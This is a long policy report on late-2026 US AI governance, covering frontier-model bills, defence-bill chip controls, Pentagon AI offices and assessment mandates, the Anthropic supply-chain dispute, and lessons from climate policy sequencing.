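A unanimous committee vote partly reflects what members agreed to leave out. Money was harder to agree on. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised authorised funding for CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to $100 million, and another that would have let it hire enough technical experts. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office complained that Republicans had voted down some Democratic proposals, and that others could not be brought up without putting a whole bill at risk.

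Splitting the draft allowed the easier parts to advance but sacrificed some bargaining power. A single bill would have given a member who wanted teacher training a reason to accept audits of AI companies. Obernolte said in September that the parts could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has three tiers of duties, and companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets them out:

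| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
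| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Give a licensed verification organisation continual access to judge its precautions |

The bill measures revenue and spending over three years. Counting spending lets it reach companies that invest heavily before they earn much, which California's SB 53 does less well. A laboratory with no revenue would still escape the bill's higher tiers. Fines for breaking the reporting, audit and verification rules run up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day.

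AI companies would gain some protection too. The emergency order would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify its order, and could then challenge the order in court. Anthropic had no such procedure in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against its models.

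The most disputed clause would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected to the clause in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The group also pointed out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

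On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preserve any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

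Trahan will not need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House next year, but she will still need four in the Senate. The revision could make those four votes harder to get, because a single set of rules is much of what the industry and its allies in Congress want from a federal law. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Even the choice between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline could be disputed.

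Not all Republicans want preemption, however. The same day, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah joined Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer in publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. Maloy praised the outline for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office.

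The SAFE AI outline and Trahan's revision are similar enough that their sponsors could plausibly merge them, which would reduce the competition between proposals that held up legislation in September. But by the end of November neither group had published the text of its bill, and definitions and deadlines often cause trouble, as they did with SB 1047.

### A committee for AI

Congress has also been arguing about who should write AI laws. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI. He told WFTV's Associated Press reporter that there was a perception that "we haven't done anything" since Senate Democrats formed an AI working group three years earlier. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, promised a joint committee of both chambers. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate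 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he has not said whether he wants a new committee.

Institutional inertia explains part of the resistance in both chambers. Incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handles much of AI policy, said that taking the subject away from it and other committees "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the new committee, although he supported Van Hollen for leader and calls AI a national emergency.

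A senator could oppose a new AI committee for reasons other than protecting jurisdiction. The existing committees already have staff, draft bills and the power to send legislation to the floor, while select and joint committees often can only investigate. The House's select committee on climate change, which sat from 2007 to 2011, could not write legislation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that power, and it dominated American nuclear policy for much of the period from 1946 to 1977. An AI committee with similar powers would have to take them from the committees now resisting it, and setting it up would take up part of a two-year Congress. Van Hollen's own plan included moving bipartisan AI bills through the Senate and strengthening oversight by existing committees.

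After the 2001 attacks, Congress found it much harder to reorganise itself than to reorganise the executive branch. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It urged each chamber to put a single committee in charge. The House made its homeland security committee permanent the next year, but other committees kept much of their authority over the department.

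House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, with more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. A caucus is a voluntary group with no authority over legislation, so no committee chair had to give up any power for it to form.

### Why popular ideas fail

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% said the technology was developing too fast. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

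A proposal with this much public support has failed in the Senate before. In 2013, polls found that around nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on more gun buyers. That April, a bipartisan proposal to expand the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

A national poll does not show how the 60th or 67th senator will vote. These senators are likely to be Republicans who answer to voters in one state, and about two-thirds of senators will not face an election in 2028. They may worry more about a primary challenger backed by the president than about public opinion. Poll questions also cover broad aims, and someone who wants AI companies to slow down may have no view on whether a federal law should override the one in Illinois.

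Voters also have to care enough to punish a senator who votes no. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Wiblin judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the backlash. Both can be true because a voter can feel strongly about several issues, but the poll alone probably exaggerates how many votes AI moved. The poll also combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may not care about catastrophic risk.

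Donors funded both sides of the debate over AI rules in the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, a political network that favours light national rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want stronger safeguards. So many other factors contributed to the Democrats' victory that we can't tell from the results what either side's money achieved.

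The effect of advocacy is hard to measure, even on a single clause. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Trahan softened the preemption clause five months later. The advertisements may have helped, but by then Democrats had also won the House, so a bill no longer needed Republican support to pass there.

The industry's public argument for preemption is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than nine-tenths of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on that forecast. AI companies do not all want the same bill, and some have accepted outside audits. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's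 draft bill would combine outside evaluations with an override of some state laws on the same subjects. This offers Congress a version of the trade between audits and preemption.

Trump's objections depend on the measure. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Trump has since encouraged "self-policing". But in March the White House asked Congress for a law to protect children, limit rises in electricity costs and respect intellectual property, along with a light national standard for AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats try to fit their proposals to that framework. A bill that Trump would sign needs four Republican senators instead of 11. However, he is most likely to reject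 the duties that safety advocates most want to place on AI companies.

### Riding on the defence bill

A measure that cannot pass alone can sometimes pass inside a larger bill. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises spending, every year for over half a century. Each chamber passes its own version, a small group of members negotiates a compromise, and both chambers normally vote on the result as a whole. A senator who dislikes one provision can by then stop it only by opposing the entire bill.

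The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) has carried ambitious policies before. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives the example of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began as a proposed amendment to the act and helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons. The fiscal 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The fiscal 2026 act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, mostly about the military's own use of AI.

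Presidents find the act hard to veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. The act authorises spending, but separate appropriations bills supply the money, so Wiblin overstates the effect of a veto in suggesting that it would cause a shutdown or leave the country without a defence budget.

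Negotiators and party leaders are also veto players in the negotiations, and the heads of other committees can keep out provisions on their subjects. In 2025, negotiators dropped a proposal to preempt state AI laws. They also dropped the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia and its competitors could sell them to China. Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House support.

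These defeats show why industry lobbying looks powerful in some fights and weak in others. Nvidia wanted to stop a provision, so it only had to persuade enough people to keep it out of the final text. The companies that wanted preemption needed everyone with a veto to agree, and they failed both in the negotiations and in the Senate's 99-to-1 vote.

Nvidia's position weakened sharply in the autumn of 2026, after a scandal over chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang told a House committee on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the fiscal 2027 defence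 act.

Eastland describes the three bills in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, and aims to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using such chips in other countries. The version that circulated in November contained a permanent ban, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give the United States time to negotiate with allies before applying its controls to foreign companies. Negotiators replaced an earlier ban on servicing machines that Chinese customers already own with a requirement that companies get American permission.

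The Business Times points out that Republican leaders have a reason to settle the terms before Democrats take over in January. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so these bills are less likely to be vetoed than new obligations on American AI developers. Opponents include the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, who argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should pass without measures that would harm the chip industry.

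The chip bills were not yet law as of 5 December. In July the House passed its own version of the defence bill by only 216 to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Two members switching sides would have defeated it. Compromise versions often do better, and the previous year's passed the House by 312 to 112. But this year there are other disputes, and Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

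Safety rules for frontier developers would be harder to attach to a defence bill, because they concern companies' domestic conduct and more committees would have to agree to them. Wiblin suggests starting with funding for CAISI in a must-pass deal. This would give the agency some of the staff and equipment it would need to enforce a stronger law later, and Congress would reconsider the funding that Obernolte withdrew in June.

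## Change inside defence and security institutions

When Congress or the president orders a change in defence policy, the Department of Defense has to find the money, staff and software to carry it out. The department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has about three million people. Its efforts to manage AI since 2018 show which parts of this work take time.

### Why carrying out a law takes years

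The US Department of Defense plans its budget so far ahead that a new office usually has to start with money budgeted for other units. The department opened the office of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in February 2022, with 200 to 300 staff from existing units and about $500 million. Federal News Network's *DoD names CIO as acting official to deliver 'end-to-end' integration* (2022) reported that the office would first go through budget planning as a single unit for fiscal 2024, which began 20 months after the office opened. Congress did not pass that year's defence appropriations until March 2024. Until then, the government ran on stopgap funding, which normally rules out new programmes.

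Military procurement is slow for a different reason. Large purchases usually become *programmes of record*, with their own budget lines and formal requirements. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office and once led Project Maven, told a House subcommittee that such programmes suit scale but not speed (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven began using AI to search drone video in 2017. Nine years later, the department was still turning Maven's successor into a programme of record, although the new system already had more than 50,000 users. For smaller purchases, officials can use "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many procurement rules. Stanley said the office had cut the time to award some of these from years to as little as 45 days.

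Even after a contract is signed, a security official has to authorise software before it can run on a military network, and engineers may have to connect it to old systems that weren't designed to share data. Congress tried to speed this up in the fiscal 2026 defence act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a section that sets time limits for authorising cloud software, and another that requires the defence department to classify its *technical debt*, the future cost of shortcuts in software development.

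Recruits also face delays, with a new top-secret clearance taking roughly eight months in 2024. Ordinary civil-service pay is capped just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies offer. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to organise a reserve of outside AI experts.

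Permission to hire does not always lead to hiring, however. The department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the military use AI safely and lawfully, but had filled three by February 2026 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. They gave the restructuring as the obstacle, rather than pay or clearances.

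The US Department of Defense's AI office replaced an earlier AI centre in 2022 and reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the under secretary for research and engineering. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls the move "an effective demotion". In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, though ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes continue unchanged. Writing the documents that give an office its powers can take years, much longer than renaming it. The DoD Inspector General found that two of these documents were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after the office opened, and that the rest of the department lacked a clear account of the office's role.

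Even with a clear role, the office would depend on others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that the office writes guidance on responsible AI, while the military services and defence agencies carry it out with their own people and money. Of the 64 tasks the department set itself in 2022, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, complained in May 2025 that the department had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

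The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

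To reduce delays, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a Barrier Removal Board in January 2026. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board could quickly remove unnecessary paperwork, but it can't supply engineers, and some of the rules it can waive exist for safety. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth includes testing and evaluation among the areas where the team should remove barriers.

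### From an AGI committee to an "AI futures" committee

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act is the clearest attempt by Congress to make the military plan for advanced AI. It began as U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2025. The bill defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The committee would have studied how AGI might arrive, what adversaries were doing and how the military could use it. It would also have written a strategy for adopting AGI, including ways to pay for it such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees.

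House and Senate negotiators put a rewritten version into the compromise defence bill that December, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported. The new version renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and omitted the financing tools and the definition of AGI.

The committee got a larger job, although its new name sounds more cautious. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the final text, which requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks. The committee must also consider how commanders would keep control of operations and how people could override an AI system. The law requires technical guardrails in addition to the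 ethical and policy guardrails included in Rounds's bill.

The phrase "any existing" is ambiguous. If it means existing when the act became law on 18 December 2025, the best models of late 2026 may already fall within the committee's remit. If it means existing whenever the committee meets, the members must always plan for the next generation. Both readings are defensible, but the second seems closer to the purpose.

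The law names 13 officials to the committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the five services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the head of the AI office. These officials can move budgets and staff, which a panel of specialists could not. But they are also among the busiest people in the department, and the law gives the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members will send subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later.

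The deadlines allow little time for delay. The department had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027. If it met quarterly from April, the committee could hold four meetings before the report was due, compared with two if it started in October.

Nobody outside the department seems to know which of these happened. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and no announcement appears to have followed by early December. The law does not require an announcement, so its absence is weak evidence of failure. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as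 Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), suggested that the committee study whether AI could rapidly speed up AI research and how to detect secret AI development in China. Stanley is a member by law, but his long written statement in May for a hearing on current science and technology does not mention the committee. That suggests it was not a priority, though the hearing was not an obvious place to discuss it.

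By contrast, the White House moved quickly on an AI body that the president wanted. Trump's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026 and published an account of it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the group asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is a member, and his post also gives him a seat on the steering committee. He could carry work between the two groups, or could reasonably decide that one AI committee is enough.

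Goldwater-Nichols changed officers' behaviour partly because it made promotion depend on service in joint posts. Section 1535 imposes no comparable consequence on officials who neglect it. The main pressure will come from the report, whose unclassified part the department must publish. In June 2026, a House member submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would give the AI office a continuing duty to prepare the department for AGI. That duty could outlast the Section 1535 committee, which expires in 2027.

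### Testing the models already in use

Section 1533 of the same act deals with AI that the military already uses or may soon buy. It creates a cross-department team, led by the head of the AI office, to write a common framework for assessing models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. It must also cover how the department can use other agencies' assessments, so military buyers could rely on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead of repeating them.

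The team's deadlines overlap with faster ones from the White House:

| Deadline | What is due | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | AI Futures Steering Committee | Section 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Model-assessment team | Section 1533 |
| 3 September 2026 | New policy on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Faster procurement of the newest models | NSPM-11 |
| 1 January 2027 | Lead organisations for different uses of AI | Section 1533 |
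| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report | Section 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework | Section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems | Section 1533 |

The department therefore had to revise its buying procedures eight months before the framework for assessing what it buys is due. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the two efforts will fit together. They also point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so by January 2028 assessors may be examining systems that the military has already replaced.

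Congress left the performance standards to the team. This avoids the problem with the fixed cost threshold in SB 1047, which would soon have gone out of date if the bill had become law. But it also leaves Congress with little to measure the team against. Congress did require a briefing within 30 days of each milestone, which it did not require for the steering committee.

The law's definition of a "major" system leaves another gap. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used purely for research or testing are exempt. A tool that 40 officers use to choose targets would not need the compulsory assessment, however much harm it could do.

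Congress has been adding a little oversight of autonomous weapons each year. It required briefings on changes to the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, in the fiscal 2024 act, annual reports on approvals in the 2025 act, and notice of any waiver within 30 days in the 2026 act. This layering has given legislators more information but not control over the policy, which the department can still rewrite. The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would put much more of the policy into law.

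### Chip controls and the limits of lock-in

Security policy can change quickly. In October 2022, the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the limits. In January 2025, it added a licensing system for most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that system in May, two days before companies had to comply.

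Policy on chip sales to China reversed even faster. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of "selling out America", according to Fox News' *Hegseth moves to revolutionize American warfighting*. The Commerce Department put the change into its regulations in January 2026, replacing a presumption against such sales with case-by-case review.

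An export ban alone does not stop a Chinese company from renting the banned chips in a data centre in another country. The government addressed such rentals in a November 2026 rule, and the chip provisions in the fiscal 2027 defence bill would go further.

These reversals are difficult to reconcile with the view that security policy in general is locked in. Under Pierson's definition of path dependence, each step along a path should make turning back harder, but the president turned back with very little difficulty. The Commerce Department already had the legal power and an office to issue licences, and only a few companies sold the chips. Because the rules changed frequently, companies also had little reason to plan around any one version, so the expectations that help to entrench a policy had no time to form.

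The power to control exports looks much more durable than any decision about how to use it. Presidents of both parties kept the licensing office and relied on the same statute, even as they disagreed about what China should be able to buy. Lock-in therefore describes the office and the statute better than it describes the policy. The AI office fits this pattern too, since a new order can change its priorities in a day but can't fill seven vacancies.

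Export controls are easier to loosen than to tighten. Officials can loosen a control by approving licences, but to enforce a rule on rented chips they need to know who is using a data centre thousands of miles away, which takes inspectors, information and cooperation from other governments. A president can cancel future sales of the H200, but chips already in China will keep working for years.

Military organisation can also change quickly when the defence secretary pushes for it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials were already setting deadlines for the new command two months after Hegseth proposed it. Those deadlines are only a first step, because the command will still be subject to the same budget cycle and hiring rules as other defence organisations.

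### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following January, it issued an AI strategy that changed what it wanted from suppliers (Department of War, 2026). According to the GAO, the strategy calls for models free of company usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece critical of military AI, reports that Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly for suppliers that an adversary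 might use to spy on or sabotage government systems.

The department argues that elected leaders and military commanders, who answer to the law, should decide how to fight. A supplier with a veto could withdraw a tool during an operation and put troops in danger. If every company set its own moral rules, commanders would also have to remember which ones applied to each weapon or database.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. It also argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life, a form of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. A promise to obey the law would not have resolved either concern. As Basumallik and colleagues note, Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but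 does not require a person to control each attack. The department can also waive parts of the directive or rewrite it. Both sides could therefore agree to follow the law and still disagree about who sets limits where the law sets none.

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement statute while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic excluded from the department's contracts but free to work with other agencies. Neither was a final judgment, and Savage Minds later described the company's efforts to overturn the ban as having "mixed results".

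Even a complete victory in court might not restore the lost business. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, and striking down the risk label would not force the military to buy Claude. The label matters more for its effect on other firms. A large AI company can absorb the loss of a $200 million agreement, but defence contractors may stop using a supplier that the government has officially labelled a risk.

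The June memorandum, NSPM-11, turned the department's position into policy for all national security agencies. They must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. NSPM-11 also revoked President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security.

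The US government used procurement rules, which need no vote in Congress, to regulate whether developers may limit how armed forces use their models. This is one of the most disputed questions in military AI. The rules apply to every company that wants the work, including subcontractors. They are also easy to replace, since a later president could use the same powers to require suppliers to *keep* limits on surveillance.

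### Faster adoption and dependence on suppliers

Critics have long said that the government adopts AI too slowly. Horowitz's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes a "scaling trap" in which impressive trials never spread through the organisation. Everyday tools, at least, have now spread widely. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models. The platform had 1.2 million users by May 2026, and Stanley said in September that up to two million people were using it each week.

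These figures, which come from the official responsible for the platform, measure access and use, and are little evidence of whether the tools improve decisions. By May, just over 30,000 people had received training, about one for every 40 users. Stanley also credited AI-enabled systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That total is strong evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how accurate the strikes were.

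The main problem is now managing AI rather than acquiring it. In a separate review, the GAO found that the Defense Department and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. It has also urged Congress to require the department to decide who is responsible for identifying its AI workforce. Until the department identifies that workforce, nobody can say how large the shortage of technical staff is, because the figure of three filled posts out of ten covers only one small division.

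There are still good reasons to adopt AI faster. Adversaries will not wait for a programme of record, and officials who use advanced models every day should be better at spotting exaggerated claims about them. NSPM-11 adds that national security staff should not have worse tools than the public. The GAO treats safety work as a way to speed adoption, because soldiers are more likely to use a system they have reason to trust.

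A government may find it hard to restrain companies it depends on. Once thousands of units have built their routines around a model, switching it off disrupts the government's own work. The set-up costs and learning that Arthur described also favour the supplier. Suppose the FRONTIER Act were law and the Commerce Department wanted to suspend a model that it considered dangerous but the military used for logistics. The defence secretary would have a strong reason to oppose the suspension, whether or not the danger was real.

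NSPM-11 could sharpen this conflict. The memorandum is meant to prevent developers from being able to disable military AI, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The statute would override the memorandum, but Congress would have to decide whether to exempt military systems or give the government control of the switch.

The memorandum's remedy for dependence is to buy from several companies. This weakens any one supplier's position, as Anthropic found when the department could turn to its competitors. It does less to reduce dependence on the industry as a whole, whose companies may all oppose the same regulation. Unless the government builds its own frontier models, the military will keep buying from companies that the government may also need to regulate.

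Large customers can also use their buying power. An agency can make outside tests and prompt incident reports a condition of sale, and can pay for a second model before it needs one. If ordered to suspend its main model, an agency with a tested replacement could comply in days rather than ask for an exemption, as it probably would without one. But agencies need people to write the conditions, check the results and practise switching models. On the evidence so far, dependence is a stronger argument for hiring those people first than for keeping AI out of the department.

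## Whether partial reform helps or blocks stronger reform

Suppose Congress required AI companies to hire outside auditors but still let them release any model they liked. People who want licensing could support this law as a first step or oppose it as a substitute for licensing.

Audits might make licensing easier. Auditors would learn which tests work, officials would see how often companies failed them, and companies that passed might want the same rules for their competitors. But audits might also make it harder. Moderate legislators could feel they had dealt with the problem, companies could cite clean audits as proof that licences were unnecessary, and auditors might oppose a government office that took over their work.

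Researchers have studied this question longest in climate policy. Economists have generally recommended a carbon price, which charges polluters for each tonne of emissions through a tax or tradable permits, but most governments started with milder policies. *Policy sequencing* means arranging policies so that each one makes the next easier.

### Subsidies before carbon prices

A carbon price costs a few well-organised companies a lot and benefits everyone else a little, so the companies usually fight harder. In a 2015 article in Science, Jonas Meckling and colleagues therefore argued that governments should support clean energy first, because this creates companies and investors that gain from stricter climate policy. *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* (Hulac 2015) reports that the researchers found 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions with a carbon price by 2013. About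 two-thirds had previously guaranteed a price for renewable power or required utilities to supply a minimum share of their power from renewable sources.

This count includes only places that adopted a carbon price. Trachtman's *Building Climate Policy in the States* (2019) notes that 28 American states had adopted minimum shares for renewable power since 1990. Only ten states belonged to a carbon market in 2019, so at least 18 had set a minimum share without joining a carbon market. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* also cautions that support for green industry may not lead to carbon pricing.

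In a broader test, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and research funding, and looked at the order in which 15 countries with a national carbon price had adopted them. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15, compared with about two expected if the order were random.

The 15 cases are not fully independent, however, because Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all count as adopting a carbon price in 2003 through the European Union's shared emissions market. Treating them as one decision leaves eight cases out of 11, still far more than chance would predict. The sample also omits Finland, Sweden and other early adopters because their policy records were incomplete.

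Linsenmeier and colleagues also compared countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year with countries that had not yet done so. They counted how many of 48 combinations of policy type and economic sector each country had used. The adopters had used about 11 more on average, but the link weakened when the researchers controlled for national characteristics such as income and fossil-fuel reserves. Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies necessarily caused the later one, because a government that already planned a carbon price might have adopted other policies to prepare for it.

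#### What happened in Germany

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) say in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* that to show one policy helped bring about a stricter one, researchers must identify an obstacle to the stricter policy, explain how the first policy weakened that obstacle, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. They consider four kinds of obstacle: high costs, opposition from powerful groups, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will not do their share.

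German solar power comes close to meeting this standard. In 2000 it needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, so a large expansion would have been very expensive. Germany guaranteed producers a price, partly so that costs would fall as producers gained experience. Costs fell sharply, and the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and later set a target of at least 80% by 2050. Global markets also contributed to the fall in costs.

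The same programme shows how a first step can create new problems. Between 2012 and 2013, the surcharge that paid for it rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour, and both the public and energy-intensive companies objected. By 2016, more than 2,100 of these companies, using about a quarter of Germany's electricity, had full or partial exemptions. Pahle and colleagues think these exemptions kept the programme going. They also warn of a "bad lock-in", in which subsidies create groups that resist later reform. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, warn that companies may make excessive profits from the early stages.

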